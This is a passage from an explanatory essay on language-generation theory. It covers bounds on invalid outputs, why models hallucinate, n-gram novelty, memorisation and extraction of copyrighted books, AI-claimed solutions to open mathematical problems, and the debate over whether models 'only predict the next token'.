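invalid outputs, where C(2T, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from 2T. This is O(d log(1 + T/d)), which means at most a constant multiple of d log(1 + T/d). Each round involves two strings, the output and the example, so T rounds raise 2T questions about membership in the target. To force m mistakes, the adversary needs a list whose languages can answer these questions in at least 2^m different ways, and a small Littlestone dimension limits the number of ways.

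For d = 2, the bound is 20 invalid outputs in 1,000 rounds and 40 in a million rounds. A generator that doesn't know the number of rounds T in advance may produce more invalid outputs by a constant factor.

This qualifies the earlier incomparability result. Under the new standard, being able to classify online guarantees being able to generate. The converse still fails, since a generator never makes a mistake on the even-number list, but the list has infinite Littlestone dimension and so can't be classified online.

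Even so, the generator may make far more mistakes than the classifier. An online classifier makes at most d mistakes however long the game lasts, while the generator's bound keeps growing with T. Li and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for some lists. Their construction starts from lists like one with four languages and the core strings 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each language omits a different core string and has infinitely many strings of its own. A classifier that guesses "in" for core strings and "out" for everything else makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the target.

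Suppose the generator outputs 1. The adversary shows 2, which rules out the language without 2. If the generator then outputs 3, the adversary shows 4. The target must now omit either 1 or 3, so one of the two outputs was already invalid. If the generator outputs 1 again in the third round, the adversary chooses the language without 1, and if it outputs 3 again, the language without 3. A string that belongs to only one language doesn't help, since the adversary can choose a different language. In each case, the generator has made two mistakes in three rounds. With 2^m core strings and as many languages, the adversary can force m mistakes, though a classifier still makes at most one.

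A finite VC dimension gives no such protection. In an example from the 2026 paper, each language consists of all the prefixes of some infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that contains only 0s from some point on. The VC dimension is 1 because if one string is a prefix of another, no language contains the longer without the shorter, and if neither is a prefix of the other, no language contains both. The adversary shows longer and longer prefixes, choosing each one to disagree with the generator's latest output. For example, if it has shown 0 and 01 and the generator outputs 010, it shows 011. It can make every output invalid for T rounds, however large T is.

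A generator can still succeed in the limit on this list by adding zeros to the longest example so far. This works once the examples have passed the target's last 1, but the adversary can choose a target where that happens arbitrarily late.

For countable lists, whether the ability to classify guarantees the ability to generate therefore depends on the standard for the generator:

| Standard for the generator | Does online learnability guarantee it? | Does PAC learnability guarantee it? |
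|---|---|---|
| Only valid outputs from some point on | Yes | Yes |
| A worst-case number of invalid outputs that grows more slowly than T | Yes | No |
| Only valid outputs after a fixed number of distinct examples | No | No |

Some results on sample size also look less alarming when we count mistakes instead of examples. Arenas and colleagues found families of four regular languages for which uniform generation needs at least 2^10,000 examples. But for any list of N languages, some generator makes at most log₂ N mistakes in total, which is two mistakes for four languages. Li and colleagues credit this bound to Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold.

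Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, also let a generator make infinitely many mistakes, but they measure the long-run rate separately for each target and each order of examples. Even if that rate must be zero, a generator can then succeed on some uncountable collections that don't allow generation in the limit. But the worst-case count of mistakes can still be high. If the target is all the positive integers except a finite set, the rate of mistakes can fall to zero for any fixed target. Yet after any number of rounds, all the generator's outputs might be invalid, because the missing numbers might be exactly the ones it has output.

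All of these bounds assume valid examples, but real training text contains errors. Li and colleagues also analyse a game in which the examples need not fit any language on the list. For each language, they subtract the number of examples outside it from the number of outputs outside it, and call the difference the regret. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the worst-case regret is still below a constant multiple of √(dT log(1 + T/d)). But on one list where a generator makes at most two mistakes with valid examples, the adversary can force a regret of at least T/3 when any examples are allowed.

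The August 2026 paper discloses that its main technical ideas emerged from extended work between the researchers and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. The prefix example is short enough to check by hand, but the proofs of the upper bounds are longer and would benefit from independent checking.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues study a trained model's probabilities instead of a game. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. The error rate, err, is the total probability the model assigns to strings in E. Under ancestral sampling, this is the share of invalid outputs.

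They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the distribution of the training text and count as valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. To turn the language model into a classifier, they label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is this classifier's error rate, then

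err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the share of the training text those strings make up.

The inequality assumes that the training text contains no errors, but it makes no assumptions about the model's architecture or how it was trained. Its proof takes only a few steps:

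1. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share s of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least s.
2. Suppose it wrongly rejects valid strings that make up a share r of the training text. Then the model gives strings below the threshold a total probability of at least r − δ.
3. At most |V|/|E| of that can belong to valid strings, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors.
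4. Adding the two amounts gives err ≥ s + r − |V|/|E| − δ. Each half of the test contributes half of the classifier's error rate, so s + r is 2 × err_iiv.

For a model that responds to prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any one prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of erroneous responses to any one prompt.

Suppose people ask a model for birthdays in a fixed format, so that each question has one right date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, though the training text always gives a date. The model gives the right date for 80 per cent of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the rest.

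The threshold is 1/364, and 1/365 falls just below it. For the unknown birthdays, the classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on 20 per cent of the valid half of the test and never wrong on the other half, so err_iiv is 0.10. The strings above the threshold are the known birthdays, which account for 80 per cent of both the training text and the model's probability, so δ is zero. The bound is

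2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.195

The model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 0.20.

A model can still avoid errors without violating the inequality. If it outputs "I don't know" for the birthdays it lacks, its error rate is zero. But it then gives 20 per cent of its probability to a response that never occurs in the training text, so δ is 0.20 and the bound drops below zero.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. One of their counterexamples is a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Their argument applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining, because minimising log loss tends to remove miscalibration. If δ isn't zero, rescaling the probabilities of all the strings above the threshold by some common factor would reduce the loss. They reproduce charts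 from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### How many facts a model has to guess

The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on the rate of hallucination, whereas the strict definition Kalavasis and colleagues use treats rare and common errors alike.

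The 2025 paper extends the earlier bound to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". Suppose the right answers have no pattern, as with birthdays, and call a question a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. Let sr be the number of singletons divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is again the smallest number of errors for any question. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of observations that have occurred only once.

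Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is approximately true, but only with a lot of data. With δ = 0, the formula's lower bound on the error rate is about 8 per cent for a million training examples and about 18 per cent for 100 million.

Errors can come from a model's form as well as from missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it gives "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same words with "He". If the two prompts are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", any trigram model is wrong at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, because the model would still use only the previous two words.

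### Limits of the bound

The general inequality is uninformative when valid responses outnumber errors, which may well happen with a request for a poem. A single true-or-false question can also make it useless for a whole collection of prompts, because the question has only one wrong answer, which makes the subtracted term |V|/|E| at least 1. We can limit this problem by applying the inequality separately to groups of similar prompts, and the paper has a different version for multiple-choice questions.

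The classifier in the inequality is also just the model's own probability function with a threshold, not the best possible classifier, so it may do badly on a task that another classifier would do well on. Every classifier that learns from the same data must do badly at a task before the result shows that the task is hard to generate for. Birthdays that the training text doesn't mention meet this condition.

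For such birthdays, the conclusion is close to common sense, since nearly all wild guesses at a date are wrong. The more interesting claim is that pretraining encourages guessing, because a model trained on text that always gives a date tends to give one too, whether or not it has learned the right one.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests used to evaluate models. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing one of 365 dates scores 1/365 of a point more on average than abstaining. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so that guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

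### Reconciling the two results

Classification can be impossible where generation is easy, and a language model's classification errors can still put a lower bound on its generation errors, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Li, Raman and Tewari let a generator output any valid new string, however rare. Kalai and colleagues get a substantial bound only when the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated to the training text. Their classification task is also a single test with a fixed mixture of strings, while a PAC learner must cope with every distribution.

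A finite version of the even-number list shows the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 even numbers, all valid, and a million odd numbers, of which 10,000 are valid. Half of the training text is even numbers and half is valid odd numbers, with each number equally likely within its half.

A generator that outputs only even numbers makes no errors, but it never produces half of what the training text contains, so δ is 0.5 and the inequality gives no positive bound. A second model has learned to produce odd numbers half the time but hasn't learned which are valid, so it spreads that half evenly over all of them. The even numbers' probabilities are above the threshold and the odd numbers' are below it, so δ is zero. The classifier wrongly rejects all the valid odd numbers, which makes err_iiv 0.25 and the bound about 0.49, while the model's actual error rate is 0.495.

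Both systems lack the same knowledge about odd numbers. The first avoids errors by leaving odd numbers out, and the second makes errors because it produces odd numbers as often as the training text does.

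## When is the output new?

The formal game prevents copying by requiring new outputs, but an output counts as new if it differs in any way from every string shown so far.

This condition is too weak for long strings and too strict for short ones. Deleting one comma from *Pride and Prejudice* probably produces a string that nobody has written before, but the result is still a copy of the novel. "Yes" occurs in any large collection of English text, so a model that answers "yes" repeats a training string, even if nobody has asked that question before.

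Length alone makes novelty easy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 strings of four tokens. A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion of these strings, or fewer than one in 600,000. A program that picks four tokens at random will therefore almost always produce a string that is new but meaningless.

### Counting familiar word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. Measuring what share of an output's n-grams never occur in the training text is more informative than checking whether the whole output occurs there. A 100-word passage, for example, contains 91 ten-word sequences. If a model copies the passage from its training text and changes one word in the middle, ten of those sequences are probably new, but the other 81 are still in the training text and reveal the copy.

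People repeat phrases too, so the percentage needs a human baseline. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues compared each model's output with human text from its test set. For models trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, 2 to 3 per cent of two-word sequences were new, against 6 per cent in the human text. For three-word sequences, 17 to 22 per cent of the models' were new, against 31 per cent of the human ones. Most of the models' sequences of five or more words were new, and for sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

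Merrill and colleagues got a different pattern from a larger model in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024). They tested Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters, against its training corpus, the Pile. The Pile's own validation text made a poor baseline, because a quarter of it shared a 50-gram with the training text. They used documents from another corpus, Dolma, written after the Pile's cutoff. Pythia's text was slightly more novel than these documents for n-grams of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. (A figure caption in the paper gives the reverse for the longer ones, apparently by mistake.)

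Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the model and its training data may explain the difference from the earlier study. They found that larger Pythia models produced less novel text than smaller ones. The baselines may also matter, since any overlap between McCoy's test sets and the training text would make the human writing look less original than it was.

A long match isn't always a sign of plagiarism. One 64-gram that Pythia produced imports Linux libraries and occurs 213,000 times in the Pile. Programmers repeat such lines because the software requires them.

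Nonsense scores well on n-gram novelty, and so does a careful paraphrase of someone else's paragraph. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) therefore compares the measure with human judgements of whether an expression makes sense, suits its context and seems new. The study covers OLMo and OLMo-2, two model families whose training text is public. Its method estimates a word's probability without fixing n in advance, by finding the longest run of immediately preceding words that occurs in the corpus and counting how often the word follows it there. Suppose a model writes "the moon tasted of tin", and the corpus contains "tasted of" 1,000 times but never "moon tasted of". If "tin" follows "tasted of" twice, its probability is 0.002. An expression counts as more novel when the average probability of its words is lower.

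The researchers then fit a statistical model that relates this measure to the judgements while allowing for differences between annotators, topics and language models. They limit the main study to models with known training text, because nobody can measure n-gram novelty accurately without it. Nobody can therefore measure it accurately for a commercial model whose developer keeps the training text secret.

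### New wording for old content

Semantic novelty requires an output's content to be new, so deleting a comma or paraphrasing a paragraph produces nothing new. Even the answer "yes" can be new, because its meaning depends on the question. This standard is hard to apply because someone has to find the earlier text and decide whether it has the same content.

Even experts with the literature available can get this wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. This was useful as a literature search,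 but the solutions were old, though the model's wording may have been new.

### The probability of reproducing a passage

We can also start from a training passage and measure how likely a model is to emit it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training.

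Their method takes a passage z of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50:

p_z = p(z51 | z1, …, z50) × p(z52 | z1, …, z51) × … × p(z100 | z1, …, z99)

These are the probabilities after the decoding rule, here top-k sampling with k = 40, has adjusted them. A next-token model can score strings as well as sample them, so one pass over the passage gives p_z, with no need to generate thousands of continuations. If p_z is 0.5, about half of attempts reproduce the text.

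Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p_z is at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand. Meeting this threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token (a geometric mean). As a check, they ran Meta's Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one novel, no passage had a p_z as high as 10^−13 per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. A p_z above the threshold is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the passage, meaning that its parameters encode the text in some form.

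The 100-token window moves forward ten characters at a time to cover a whole book. The table shows how much of each book's text lies in continuations that reach a given probability.

| Model | Book | p_z at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
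| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but averages hide the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but effectively all of *1984*. Its coverage of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1 per cent threshold was about 49 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are of similar size. Longer prompts can reveal more memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token ones.

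These figures are for passages extracted piece by piece, using the true preceding text as the prompt. For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover the whole book. They started Llama 3.1 70B with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and ran beam search, feeding the model's output back to it 50 tokens at a time. Their program inserted a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. This procedure produced all 304 pages nearly verbatim, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

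Extraction probability avoids the problem with "yes", because a match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it doesn't establish which source a model memorised. Microsoft's Phi 4 was trained on text that left out whole copyrighted books, but it reproduced some passages from one of the test books. Those passages were quotations from the King James Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and other widely copied texts.

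Because p_z still counts only exact continuations, it would be zero for a model that always changed one comma. The results are therefore a lower bound on copying. They also depend on the decoding rule. In later work, the researchers found that beam search can often produce, on the first attempt, a near-verbatim version of a passage that top-k sampling emits about once in a thousand attempts. Finally, p_z doesn't measure how often ordinary requests lead to copying, because few users paste in 50 tokens of a novel and ask for the rest.

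### Do models only recombine?

According to Cooper and colleagues, authors who sue AI companies over training data make the broader claim that language models are "giant copy machines" that store copies of particular works and recombine them in their outputs. A plausible argument for this is that a model's parameters come from its training text, so whatever it writes must come from there too. The companies reply that models contain only "statistical correlations". The results on books count against both positions, since Llama 3.1 70B stores some whole books, but most models don't store most books.

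Whether language models only recombine pieces of their training text depends on how large the pieces are. Every possible output recombines tokens, just as every English novel recombines the letters of the alphabet. Llama also reproduces long passages of *Harry Potter*, but the models McCoy and colleagues tested mostly wrote five-word sequences that were absent from their training text.

The premise that a model learns only from its training text is also out of date. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model also learns from checks on its own attempts, and the results of those checks needn't appear in any text.

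The claim is harder to assess if the pieces are ideas. A *new string* is wording that hasn't occurred before. A *new combination* joins known ideas in a way nobody has before. A *new result* settles a question whose answer nobody knew and no routine method would have supplied. The sum of 48,613 and 27,958 is therefore not a new result, even if nobody has ever added them. A proof that combines only known techniques can still settle an open question, so a model can produce a new result by recombining existing ideas.

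Mathematics is a good place to test for new results. If someone has checked that a problem is open, there is no published solution to copy. A computer can also check whether a proof is valid if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and no comparable check exists for essays or novels. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) places formal proof verification in the highest of five levels of feedback, where every output can be checked immediately and with certainty.

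### Open problems under controlled conditions

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove a fixed Lean statement within 72 hours and a $300 budget. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

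A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the extra three was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Repeated doubling, as in the first set, gives a largest number of half of 2^n, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 of 2^n. Astra's proof shows that no fixed fraction works, because for any positive fraction, there is some large n for which the largest number can be below that fraction of 2^n.

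This result is new, and the evidence for that is strong. Nobody had a proof in August 2026, and the literature contained the conjecture and partial results but no disproof, so Astra couldn't have copied the answer. The Lean checker accepted Astra's proof only because it proved exactly the statement the researchers had supplied.

It is less clear how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom mention the mathematician Terence Tao's spectrum, which runs from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that amount to real research. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only a simple change to a familiar method. Bloom tried to exclude such problems, but he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous one may need only a small tweak that everyone had missed. Even deciding when two proofs are the same is hard. After a first look,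 they judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, while its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially one.

According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of problems solved by people or AI systems had risen to 17 of 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

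On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. If the claims hold, the release contains far more new results than the Epoch test, but the evidence for them is weaker.

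Only 42 per cent come with a complete Lean proof. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom finalised the formal statements before giving them to any model. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed the match for OpenAI's release by 10 October. By then, OpenAI had repaired 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on.

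The concern about matching has already arisen in practice with an earlier OpenAI result. In September the company released a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may therefore be new and correct even if the paper describes a different argument.

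OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It released a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a turning needle can sweep out. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast certain algorithms can be. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the disproof has a Lean version and that a group including two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis will examine it. The third claim concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Outsiders can't assess it yet because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists reviews it.

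OpenAI has said that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His objection affects how much credit the model deserves, but a correct proof of an open conjecture is a new result however much help the model had.

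Some of the strongest results rely heavily on older mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that this was mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep known theorem that the paper could cite.

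The most striking October manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The nontrivial zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin region at the edge of this strip, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. The manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Someone outside OpenAI has rechecked its Lean proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim.

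Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So even if the model mostly combined known methods, it proved something mathematicians had not known.

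## Does "it only predicts the next token" show anything?

People who doubt that such results involve any reasoning often say that a language model only predicts the next token. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A language model predicts the next token.
2. It does nothing else.
3. Something that does nothing but predict doesn't reason, plan or mean anything.

The conclusion that a language model doesn't reason, plan or mean anything follows only if "predict" has the same meaning throughout the argument. People use the premise "it only predicts the next token" in three ways. On the *training reading*, developers trained the model to give a high probability to the token that came next in a text. On the *output reading*, the model returns a probability for every possible next token. On the *internal reading*, the computation inside the network deals only with the next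 token, and nothing in it represents what comes later in the sentence.

### Training without a true next token

As a description of training, "it only predicts the next token" fits pretraining exactly. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat". After "The cat sat", the right answer is "on" because someone wrote the sentence that way.

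Instruction tuning also has right answers, which are the tokens of the example responses. This weakens the case made in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an article in the magazine The Argument that contrasts today's assistants with the 2019 model GPT-2. Given "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with invented details in the style of a history textbook. The article concludes that assistants aren't simply next-token predictors, because developers later train them to follow instructions. But a model can learn to follow instructions by predicting the next token of good answers. The example shows that developers changed which text the model predicts, and they could have done this while still training it to predict the next token.

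Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is harder to describe as next-token prediction. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a model adds up the primes below 20 one at a time and ends with 77. The total is correct, so the model earns a reward of 1. It would have earned the same reward by starting from the largest prime or by adding the primes in pairs. The tokens in the working have no true next tokens to be compared with, because nobody had written the working before the model did.

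Garrin McGoldrick wrote a short article on this point that started a long argument on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, in September 2026. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), who found the article convincing, quotes its main example, which compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move with the best chance of winning, and learned partly from games it played while exploring. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it "would be strange" to call the second program a next-move predictor.

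On the forum, McGoldrick admitted that the article was clumsy and restated it as three claims:

- When a model runs, it emits one token at a time given the earlier tokens, and this does look like prediction.
- In pretraining, the model predicts the token that actually came next.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards there is no true next token, and what matters is which sequence of actions earns a high reward.

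Some commenters on Hacker News objected that the feedback is a ground truth, meaning a known right answer. Lambert, who worked on the paper that introduced the method, recalls that it was originally going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But knowing that the total is 77 doesn't determine the tokens that lead up to it. Another commenter said the model explores those tokens rather than predicting them.

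A commenter called gwerbin gave a different reply, accepting the reinforcement learning term for a trained model, *policy*, which means a rule for choosing actions. But however it was trained, the policy still takes a sequence of tokens and returns a distribution over the next one. Statisticians also use "prediction" broadly, for any inference about future values in a series. These points defend the output reading well, but they don't answer McGoldrick's third claim, which is about training.

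### Can reward training still count as prediction?

The two kinds of training are closer than the forum debate suggests. At each position, pretraining adjusts the network to increase

log p(true next token | prefix)

and the simplest kind of reward training adjusts it to increase

A × log p(sampled token | prefix)

where A is positive if the whole response scored better than average and negative if it scored worse. The program therefore treats the model's own successful responses much as pretraining treats human text. One might say that the model now predicts the next token of text that would pass the check.

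This is exactly right in an idealised case. Suppose a checker gives a score of 1 to replies in the toy model that contain "thanks" and 0 to "yes please". As the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks towards zero, the ideal distribution approaches 0.59 for "no thanks" and 0.41 for "yes thanks". Among people who say "thanks", these are the proportions who refuse and accept the tea, so the probabilities still estimate a fact about people.

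But with no penalty, a model that always replies "no thanks" earns just as much reward, and its probability of 1 estimates nothing about them. There is also no obvious fact to estimate when the task is a proof that nobody has written. So the less closely reward training ties a model to the text it learned from, the less "prediction" keeps its usual meaning. How much such training changes a model in practice is unsettled, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what it "actually" does to the model among the basic open questions.

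### Three things a probability may estimate

Even when there is a true answer, predicting it differs from estimating how often each answer occurs. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines a distribution estimator as a function from an input to probabilities over the possible outputs. The estimator is good if those probabilities match the source of the data. A predictor instead maps an input to a single output and is good if it is rarely wrong. Anyone with a perfect estimator can build the most accurate predictor by always choosing the most likely output.

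They argue that people expect a language model's probabilities to match three different distributions, and often confuse the three. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of written reports of coin tosses mention heads.

| Distribution | What it describes | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How people's texts continue | 0.80 |
| Event | The coin | 0.60 |
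| Response | The best answer when someone asks for a guess | 1 |

The response probability is 1 because always guessing "heads" is right 60 per cent of the time, whereas guessing "heads" 60 per cent of the time is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The confusion has affected how researchers interpret their experiments. In 2023 Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing a model on the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", by letting it continue the phrase and by asking it which word was most likely to come next. They assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities both times. Wagner and Abend argue that the probabilities should differ, so a gap between them is not a defect. If "are" follows the phrase in 70 per cent of texts, a perfect model should give it a probability of 0.70 when continuing the phrase. When asked for the most likely word, the model should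 give "are" a probability close to 1, because it is always the right answer.

Wagner and Abend use "prediction" for a different stage of training than McGoldrick does. McGoldrick calls pretraining prediction but denies that reward training is prediction too. Wagner and Abend call pretraining distribution estimation and reserve "prediction" for giving the best response, which later training encourages. By their definition, a pretrained model becomes a predictor only when someone adds a rule for picking an output. Both usages are reasonable, so someone who says that a model "only predicts" could mean either.

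The claim that an ideal response has probability 1 assumes that one response is best. That is true for the coin and the keys, but not for a request for a joke.

### What follows from the form of the output

The output reading of premise 1 is true of every autoregressive model, after any kind of training. It is also true of people, in the sense that any source of strings with fixed probabilities can be described by its next-token probabilities. A Hacker News commenter observes that anyone watching a person type a comment sees tokens appear in order. If fitting this description ruled out planning, the columnist who writes her last line first wouldn't be planning either. So premise 3 is false on the output reading.

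The form of the output does impose some limits. Another commenter gives the example of a game in which the model has to think of a number and a person tries to guess it. In a standard transformer, everything the network has computed at a given point is a function of the text so far. If the model says it has thought of a number without writing one down, it hasn't made a private random choice. Either the text already determines the number, so it will be the same whenever the conversation begins the same way, or nothing determines it yet, so two continuations of the same game may reveal different numbers. A model with a hidden scratchpad avoids the problem by writing the number there.

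The same commenters complain that a model can open a reply with "yes" and then argue for "no" because it can't take back a token. This is a fair criticism of a model that answers immediately, though again a scratchpad helps. Both limits follow from how the system stores and commits to its choices, and neither shows that it can't reason.

### Planning a rhyme

Testing the internal reading requires looking inside the network. The best-known test is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have improvised, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or planned, choosing a likely rhyme first and then writing a line that led to it.

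Their main tool was a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's internal computations using about 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The team traced which features contributed to the ending and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

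An active feature might have no effect on later computation, so the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. Jacopin (2026), who reviews the experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* before testing it on other models, reports that this changed the final word only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word in this way made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

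TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as contrary to the view that models only predict the next word. The finding does count against the internal reading, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still returned one next-token distribution at a time. The result is also unsurprising given how pretraining works. The rhyme a poet has in mind affects the words before it, so a model can reduce its log loss on those words by working out likely rhymes early.

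The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems, either because the transcoder misses some features or because the model doesn't always plan. They also gave no figure for the strength of the intervention. Because the model and the transcoder are proprietary, nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the whole experiment.

### Evidence from other models

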